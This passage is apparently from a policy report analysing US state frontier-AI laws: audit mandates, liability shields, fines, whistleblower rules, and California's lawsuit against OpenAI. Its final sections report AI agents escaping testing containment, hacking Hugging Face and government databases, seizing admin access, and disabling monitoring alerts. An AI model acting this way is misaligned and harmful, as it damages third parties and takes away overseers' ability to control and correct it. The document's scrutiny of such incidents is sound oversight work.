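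The public could also easily take a favorable report to mean that an expert had tested the model. Morrison Foerster reads the audit's scope narrowly but still introduces the requirement as "safety audits of frontier AI models", and Cooley thinks outside verification will increase confidence in "model safety". The agency could reduce this risk by asking companies to state at the top of each summary that the auditor checked compliance and did not judge whether the model was safe.

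Supporters can reply that a limited check is better than none. Edly-Allen said the audits were meant to ensure compliance, which fairly describes what they do. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that transparency, testing and auditing should be seen as "foundational safeguards". He also worried that modest standards could become the long-term norm.

### When the client pays

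The act bans the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't address an auditor's incentive to please a company in order to be hired again. The law firm Akerman estimates that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen companies, so an auditor who offends one could lose a large part of the market. A company can change auditors every year without giving a reason, or keep a friendly one indefinitely. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't expressly disqualify staff who have them.

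Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, and investors still find those audits useful. But a federal regulator oversees the firms that audit listed companies, while the penalties in SB 315 apply only to developers. When the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Governor Pritzker for a veto, it complained that AI auditors had no established oversight mechanisms (CCIA, 2026). This is true, but it is at least as good an argument for creating oversight as for vetoing the bill.

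Publication gives auditors a reason to be careful. The lead auditor signs the report, and a favorable one would reflect badly on the auditor if a whistleblower or a serious incident later contradicted it. Having the state assign the auditor would be a stronger protection. The agency already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, so legislators could let it collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself.

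### Secrets and cost

On the morning of the House vote, Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked lawmakers to oppose the bill. Its chief executive said the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors", Akerman reports.

Security protocols can address the risks of giving auditors access fairly well. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures for protecting model weights without receiving a copy of them. Latham & Watkins also notes that developers can adapt the protocols they already use when outsiders need access to weights or carry out safety tests. The audit report could list weaknesses that would help attackers, but the company can redact those before publication.

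Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue test exempts those firms, but Kudon replied that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. A company with that much revenue can still afford lawyers, and even a $5 million audit would cost it only 1 percent of its revenue.

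A thorough audit could cost more than the fine for not having one, which is at most $1 million for a first violation. A well-known developer probably wouldn't risk the bad publicity of skipping the audit, but some companies might be tempted to buy the cheapest one that meets the legal requirements.

### Auditing without settled standards

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't identify any. Bos argued that companies can't comply with standards that don't exist. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) also saw no consensus on what auditors should follow, and CCIA warned of "process for process's sake". Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports Kudon as saying that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models.

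Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. This made lawmakers "comfortable keeping it in the bill", he told Capitol News Illinois. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that the 2028 start gives everyone time to prepare, and that a legal requirement should speed up the development of standards. It is still unclear whether there will be enough qualified auditors by then.

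The opponents' argument would be much stronger if auditors had to judge adequacy or safety. Auditors checking compliance can take most of their criteria from the company's framework and the statute. Accountants do comparable work in SOC 2 reports, which examine a company's controls over matters such as data security. A court would probably read "generally accepted auditing standards" as a reference to this kind of established practice, not as a requirement no auditor could meet.

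CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut did. But Virginia's study concerns organizations that would assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage, and those assessments are much closer to a safety audit. Illinois doesn't need to know whether objective safety metrics exist before requiring an auditor to check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

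TechNet, another industry group, raised a stronger objection when it warned of "highly subjective determinations". In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, one auditor might have accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework and found substantial compliance, while another might have reported a material deviation. Because the company chooses the auditor, it could look for one that tends to interpret frameworks generously.

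### Preparing for 2028

Guidance from the state could settle many of these questions. SB 315 gives the emergency management agency several other jobs, including setting up an incident reporting system, but doesn't direct it to write audit standards or approve auditors. Ten days after Pritzker signed the bill, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urged the agency to issue nonbinding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Such guidance would be most useful if it covered the period each audit must examine, a deadline for finishing it, and the meaning of "material" and "financial interest".

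The agency must also designate federal rules that companies can follow in place of the state's, if suitable ones exist. As Morrison Foerster points out, Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits, a condition that California and New York don't impose. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit mostly leaves out.

Law firms are already advising developers to prepare for the audit. Latham & Watkins recommends looking for auditors early and writing down who is responsible for safety decisions. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before audits become mandatory. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" or evidence in court, and advises companies to consider which parts of the process might be kept confidential under legal privilege.

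The warning also applies to trial audits. A company that discovers through a trial audit in 2027 that it has broken its framework can correct the problem before its first Illinois audit, but it may already have violated SB 53.

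## Other audit proposals and the supply of auditors

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Legislators in California and New York had earlier written outside checks into their frontier bills, but removed them. A pending Michigan bill would require an audit, and two members of Congress have proposed audits twice a year in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Several states have also considered a voluntary approach, in which the state licenses private organizations to verify AI systems and companies that pass may get some protection from lawsuits.

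| Proposal | Status | What the developer must do | Who does the checking | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law; audits from 2028 | Hire an auditor every year | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the company | Compliance with a legal duty |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft (California) | Clause dropped | Hire an auditor every year | An independent auditor the company retains | Compliance with a legal duty |
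| RAISE Act, first version (New York) | Clause dropped | Submit to an outside check | A third party | Compliance with a legal duty |
| HB 4668 (Michigan) | Pending bill | Submit to an outside audit | A third party | Compliance with a legal duty |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Hire an auditor twice a year | An organization with a federal license | Compliance with a legal duty |
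| SB 813, March 2025 version (California) | Replaced | Nothing; certification is optional | A private body chosen by the attorney general | A defense against most injury and damage claims |
| SB 813, enacted text (California) | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Nothing; verification is optional | A private body chosen by a state agency | Evidence to use in court |
| HB 628 (Ohio) | Introduced | Nothing; verification is optional | An organization with a state license | A presumption in its favor in court |

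### The clauses that California and New York dropped

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the results would have gone to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Illinois enacted much the same requirement a year later. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had an audit clause, but it was removed before the governor signed the bill.

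CSIS attributes both removals to industry opposition, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. California legislators also cut audit clauses from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. By July 2026, the state had enacted no audit requirements for AI.

Four trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wrote in a letter on another bill that the existing AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who follow clear standards, protect confidential information and face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who may carry them out and how.

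That is only partly convincing, because the same groups resisted attempts to write those rules. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a state registry of AI auditors, the Chamber called it "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to the meeting-summary site Citizen Portal. When another bill proposed a seven-member commission to set standards, the Chamber objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which it said work "over many years". If compulsory audits must wait for those bodies to set standards, they will begin long after the models they were meant for have arrived.

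Michigan's HB 4668 is the only other state frontier bill in the CSIS comparison that still requires an audit. It would reach some companies that Illinois leaves out, because it has no revenue test. CSIS thinks legislators might still soften or remove the audit requirement, as happened in California.

### Twice-yearly audits in the federal draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026. The draft would override some state laws, but its audit duty is stricter than any state's. It would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

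These companies would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" every six months. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would grant the licenses, write the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke the license of an auditor that broke them. It would also receive the audit results and could refer problems to the US attorney general. Illinois officials can also access audit reports, but no state agency there licenses auditors or can suspend them.

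The federal auditor would also judge whether a company's framework is adequate, which the Illinois compliance audit does not require. A federal auditor could report that a company's threshold for hacking ability was too high, while an Illinois auditor only has to check that the company applied it. The draft gives auditors access to staff as well as records, so a federal auditor could also question the people who set the threshold.

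However, an auditor can't call a threshold too high without a view of how much risk is acceptable. The trade groups' complaint about missing standards is therefore stronger here than in Illinois, and CAISI would have to do a lot of work before two auditors could be expected to reach the same conclusion about the same framework.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, considers the draft more demanding than the European Union's AI Act, under which manufacturers can declare their own products compliant. He compares the draft to product-safety law, where someone checks a product before it reaches the market. But the Assembly committee describes a duty to audit on a fixed schedule, so a company could release a model just after one audit and wait almost six months for the next.

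Anthropic proposed a different kind of outside check the same month. Under its plan, developers would regularly give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review and state whether it disagreed with the company's overall risk assessment. It could publish its concerns freely as long as it protected confidential information. In Illinois, by contrast, the company publishes the audit findings. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer for money.

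### Verification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

The voluntary bills don't require an audit, so a company needs a reason to pay for one. The original incentive was reduced liability, meaning less of a duty to compensate people the company's products injure.

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as the fullest version of this trade. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 text, under which a private body would have applied to the attorney general with a plan for judging AI models and applications. The plan had to explain how the body would audit developers, deal with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and handle a company that fell short after certification. If the attorney general approved, the body could have certified models for three years before reapplying.

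A developer could then choose to have its model certified. If the model later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defense in court unless the misconduct was intentional. It would have protected both the developer and businesses that used the model.

Supporters argued that the technology changes too quickly for ordinary regulators. They said expert bodies could update their standards as models improved, while the state kept the power to dismiss a bad certifier. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the approach for offering companies predictability without heavy-handed regulation, but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify good faith.

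The main danger is that the certificate removes a reason to be careful. Suppose a $6 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. That would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that skipped it could face an average of $20 million a year in compensation (2 percent of $1 billion), while one that installed it would have a good defense. With a certificate, neither company would owe anything, and skipping the safeguard would save $6 million. Whether companies installed it would then depend on whether the certifier required it.

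The Senate committee doubted that certifiers would be strict enough, because they would compete for customers and a lenient one would attract more business. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's status if a model it had approved caused significant harm, which is a serious threat to an organization that depends on income from certification. But revocation would come only after the harm, and the bill had no clear system for monitoring certifiers before then and would have let them audit their own independence.

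The committee also worried about businesses that use certified models. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. A business with this protection might prefer not to investigate problems, since knowing about them could make its misconduct look intentional.

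The Consumer Attorneys of California made probably the best argument against the shield. Courts already let a defendant argue that it followed a sound industry standard, so a good certificate would help a careful company without any new law. The shield would matter most when the certificate was undeserved. Supporters could answer that companies want to know in advance what they will gain from verification, and that an argument that might persuade a jury years later is a weak incentive.

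Giving up some of the threat of lawsuits in return for expert testing might be worthwhile for the catastrophes that frontier laws address. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so that threat does little to deter a disaster that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But the 2025 bill covered injuries of every size, including ordinary accidents, where lawsuits work reasonably well.

### How SB 813 became law without the shield

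McNerney agreed at the April 2025 hearing to replace the complete defense with a "rebuttable presumption". A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless it found admissible evidence to the contrary. This would give the developer little extra protection, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case.

The bill stalled that year. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the changes between versions, shows that legislators later removed the presumption and added a state commission on AI safety standards. By June 2026, the commission was to write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to go further. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission too. The software trade association BSA welcomed that change but still called a state framework premature.

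Governor Newsom signed the pared-down SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The agency can draw on existing standards and no longer has to write its own. The organizations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

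The law keeps a small part of the original trade. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't require the audit to have been favorable, so an injured person could presumably use a critical one against the company. A voluntary audit is therefore a legal risk as well as a benefit, and a company that expects an unfavorable result has good reason not to commission one.

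Newsom signed Bauer-Kahan's registry bill, AB 1405, the same day. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove auditors. Illinois has no comparable system. The agency will have little frontier work to supervise, though, because SB 53 still doesn't require an audit. An auditor who checks one framework against both states' laws would probably need to register, but one who checks it only against Illinois law might not.

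The registry bill also became weaker on independence. An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law forbids them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. It also bars anyone from conducting an audit if their interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but an auditor can easily hide the hope of a later job with the company.

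### Licensing bills in other states

SB 813's sponsor, the outside group that promoted it, was Fathom. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that similar bills would follow in several states. The results so far are modest:

- Virginia ordered a legislative commission to study the idea in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026).
- Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, in which expert bodies check products against safety standards set by the state.
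- Minnesota's SF 4636 would create a state license for verification organizations, with an advisory council.
- Ohio's HB 628 would also create a license, for organizations that verify how companies reduce AI risks.

Ohio's bill is closest to the original trade. Citizen Portal reports that a witness at a committee hearing pointed to a draft provision that would create a rebuttable presumption in court for developers that complete the process. She compared the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark shows that an electrical product has passed a safety test. She expected schools and health-care buyers to be among the first to prefer verified products.

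Demand for audits from insurers could matter more than legal protection. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks insurers could require an independent evaluation before covering an AI company or a business that depends heavily on AI, according to The Decoder. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has more reason than a certifier to care about the audit's quality.

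### How much an audit can establish

Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier developers and aims more to make these audits possible than to do them all itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for such audits. Its contributors include people from METR, the testing groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and the safety-testing company UL Solutions, though they don't all endorse every claim.

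The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the time and access each level would require.

| Level | Time | Access | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | Limited non-public information | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
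| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information | No |

An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. Every audit possible today, including the one in Illinois, falls short of that level and so relies partly on the company's honesty. A developer that kept a damaging test result out of its files might well get a favorable report.

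The Illinois audit seems to fall between the two lower levels. Like AAL-2, it covers the whole company and gives the auditor unredacted documents, but it doesn't guarantee interviews or access to models. The federal draft is closer to AAL-2. If such an audit takes several months, a company that needs two a year would be under audit most of the time. Brundage and colleagues might see that as an advantage, since they want audit findings to lapse once the facts behind them change. They propose regular deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

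The paper also proposes that auditors choose their own tests and criteria, whereas Illinois has them check the company's. Choosing their own would let auditors catch weak thresholds but would also give them a great deal of discretion. To stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, the paper proposes standard contract terms, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

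### Access and computing costs

An auditor needs more than documents to investigate what thousands of AI agents did. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free for its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

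A $400,000 expense could be prohibitive for a small nonprofit, though it is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million. Without free credits, some investigations wouldn't happen. Fortune (2026) reports that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access.

But free access also lets a company decide how much investigating it will support. An investigator who relies on one family of models to read the logs may also miss the kinds of misconduct those models tend to overlook. An auditor with its own computing budget could run the same logs through models from several companies and compare the results.

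### Are there enough auditors?

Fathom told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify as certifiers under SB 813. This is a rough estimate from a group with an interest in the answer. A coalition opposing the bill wondered whether anyone except Fathom could meet the requirements.

A handful of auditors might be enough for the Illinois audit. If the law covers a dozen companies and each audit takes one team a month, a single team could do them all in a year. Federal audits would need more people. Two audits a year for 12 companies, at three months each, would take 72 team-months, or six teams working full time for a year. Six teams is a small number by the accounting industry's standards, but each would need people who understand frontier models, computer security and biological weapons, and who don't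 work for a developer.

Finding independent auditors is likely to be harder than finding enough auditors. The people best qualified to audit a frontier developer are often the ones it would most like to hire. Long cooling-off periods would protect independence but shrink an already small pool. According to CSIS, Europe's code of practice lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it can't find adequate experts, which gives it little reason to search hard.

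Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The history of financial auditing gives some support to Illinois's decision not to wait. Federal law required listed companies to publish audited accounts from the 1930s, but Congress created the PCAOB to oversee auditors only in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Compulsory audits can evidently come before close supervision of auditors, although the lack of supervision cost Enron's investors heavily. The comparison is less reassuring about the audit work itself, because a financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, while an AI auditor has no outside record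 to confirm what a model can do.

Ziosi and others conclude in their Carnegie report that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating frontier AI. California's two new laws may eventually help Illinois as well, since an Illinois developer could choose an auditor that California has vetted. But the Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. California has until that same day to publish its criteria for verification organizations, and its registry may not open until a year later.

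## Penalties, whistleblowers and the first enforcement

In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue a frontier developer for penalties, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report dangers, since employees may see problems that never reach a published report or an auditor. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over hacking by its models, it relied on laws much older than SB 53.

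### Who can act against a developer

All three laws let the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer doesn't publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Illinois adds a penalty for skipping the yearly audit. The amount depends on how severe the violation is.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
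|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Fines the state agency can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Only by whistleblowers | None | None |

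None of the statutes explains how to count violations. If a company skips the same required test before releasing five models, it has presumably broken its framework five times. California's maximum penalty would then be $5 million. In New York and Illinois, the maximum could be $13 million: $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each of the other four. The company would probably argue that a breach is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has ruled on an earlier one, which would reduce the maximum to $5 million.

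Cal OES has the weakest role of the three agencies. It collects and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, demand documents or impose a fine.

New York's statute leaves lawsuits over safety failures to the attorney general, although the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the office in the Department of Financial Services as the act's enforcer. The office can write regulations, but it can penalize a large developer only for problems with its disclosure statement or for not paying its share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). That adds up to $365,000 a year, though the attorney general could presumably also seek up to $1 million, because the statement is a document the act requires.

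Illinois has the shortest route from an incident report to a lawsuit, because the attorney general receives the report at the same time as the emergency management agency. In New York, the office that receives the report must first decide whether to pass it to the attorney general.

New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts. SB 53 has no such general clause, but only the attorney general can seek its penalties. All three laws preserve rights under other laws, so a person injured by a frontier model could still sue its developer for negligence.

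### How large the fines are

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of revenue. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company. Even a developer that has just passed the $500 million revenue test would lose at most 0.2 percent of its revenue to a first fine in California.

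In September 2025, the California Legislature cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York's chapter amendment cut its maximums from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. At the signing of SB 315, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", but called it a beginning (*Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips). Even the original figures would have made little difference to the largest companies, since $10 million is only 0.02 percent of $50 billion.

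Suppose a company with that revenue has promised to run a test that would delay a launch by five days, and expects the new model to raise its revenue by 2 percent. It takes in about $137 million a day, so the delay would cost it nearly $14 million in revenue. If it skips the test, its fines for that one breach could reach $3 million at most, and only if all three states sue and each wins the maximum.

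Few companies would decide on that calculation alone. A lawsuit could expose internal emails, and a public ruling that a developer had broken its safety promises might drive away business customers. Those consequences would probably worry a company much more than the fine, but they arise only if the state learns of the violation, which may take an employee willing to report it.

### Whom California protects

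SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't cover a salesperson, or an engineer on a product team who happens to see an alarming test result.

A covered employee can report that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list leaves out journalists and, more surprisingly, Cal OES.

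The danger test is hard to meet because a catastrophic risk has to be so severe. If an OpenAI safety researcher had noticed the irregular activity in May 2026 and feared that the company's agents would break into another business, that fear alone might not have met the test. The researcher would have been more likely to be protected for reporting that OpenAI had broken its framework, if there was reason to think so.

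Every large developer must also give covered employees an internal way to report problems anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that employees who suffer retaliation can sue. This right makes whistleblowers the only private parties who can enforce part of SB 53.

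If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief, which stays in force while the company appeals.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, with names removed. It should give the first indication of whether anyone is using these rules.

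### The late changes to the whistleblower rules

Earlier versions of SB 53 also covered contractors, but the California Legislature removed that coverage in the September 2025 amendments. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late changes for narrowing who is protected and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

Dropping contractors from the whistleblower protections matters because developers use outside firms to help test their models. In Anthropic's incidents, for instance, an outside contractor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Someone at that firm who noticed the error and warned the attorney general would have had no protection under SB 53.

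The best defense of the narrower rule is that California already has a general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves in place. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, so the product engineer could safely report a developer for violating its framework.

However, the general law is much less useful for warning about dangers that are legal, which is a serious gap because releasing a dangerous model can be legal under SB 53. A safety researcher could report that danger under SB 53 if it was catastrophic enough, but the product engineer probably couldn't. Calling the protection an "illusion" therefore seems too strong for safety staff, but not for contractors.

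### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee and its internal reporting channel, and it also lets employees report to the emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly also strengthened the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already protected any employee who told a government agency, in good faith, about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The product engineer who would have trouble in California could therefore report such a danger in Illinois even if it broke no law.

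The new clause in the Whistleblower Act bars retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. It doesn't specify whom the employee must tell, so it might protect someone who went to a newspaper. Because SB 315 creates no private right to sue, an employee who suffered retaliation would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act.

Illinois legislators also appear to have made a drafting mistake. They exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption cites section 30 of SB 315, which covers duties under other laws, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court would probably read the exemption as intended, but an employee deciding whether to come forward would rather not depend on a court's interpretation.

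New York's final law has no whistleblower section. The original bill's main requirements, according to MultiState, included a ban on firing employees who flag risks, but the replacement text dropped it.

Employees in New York can still use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers legal violations and substantial dangers to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and individual contractors, so a contractor who warns the authorities may be better protected in New York than in California. New York does not require frontier developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel or tell safety staff about their rights under a frontier law.

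### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face hack. At the end of September 2026, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

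In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the hack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards, and tested them in an environment with known types of weaknesses and too little oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

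Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The incidents he describes include attacks on foreign government databases holding health information. In another, he says, swarms of experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret. No court has tested it, and "lost control" could mean anything from a minor escape to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If he is right, the state may not know how serious most of the incidents were.

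### The legal grounds and OpenAI's answer

Part of the case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models without adequate containment, and misled people by assuring them it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments.

He also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance. This old legal idea covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to fix the problem. Bonta reasons that almost any internet-connected computer could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. This seems the bolder claim, because the known attacks hit particular organizations, and OpenAI can argue that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

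Bonta wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, and repayment of money that people and organizations lost because of them. He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

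The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. The state named two OpenAI entities, the foundation and the company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than half of the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant. A judge could set a much lower figure.

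OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. The company said it would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office.

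The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorized access by their models. METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But these similarities don't rebut the allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions and withheld information from investigators.

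### Why the state relied on older laws

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law generally treats breaking another law as an unlawful business practice. The $2,500 penalties Bonta is seeking would still come from the Unfair Competition Law.

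Some of his allegations resemble violations of SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and made misleading statements about its safeguards.

Bonta probably chose the older laws because SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models, and an order requiring better containment would benefit the public far more than a $1 million fine.

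A case under SB 53 would also be harder to prove than one under the Unfair Competition Law, which has no compute or casualty threshold. The state would have to show that at least one of OpenAI's models had passed the compute threshold and that the policy OpenAI broke was part of its framework. OpenAI could reply, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex, that its framework was ambiguous. It could also argue that the hack had little to do with the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the statute is about.

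The 80 incidents are also evidence that the reporting duty is too narrow. Cal OES had concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report even the Hugging Face hack, and Bonta's office learned the total only after it began investigating. Most of the incidents may have been minor, but a regulator would want to know that a company was losing control of its agents this often.

One later discovery might meet the reporting threshold. Boone reports that in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, SB 53's exception for tests designed to elicit deception wouldn't apply, and OpenAI would have had to report the incident if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

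SB 53's drafters expected other laws to apply alongside it, so the lawsuit does not show that the act has failed. The legislature wrote in its findings, according to AGORA's copy of the act, that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act also preserves duties and remedies under existing law. It may make cases under older laws easier to win, because it requires companies to publish promises that an attorney general can compare with their internal records.

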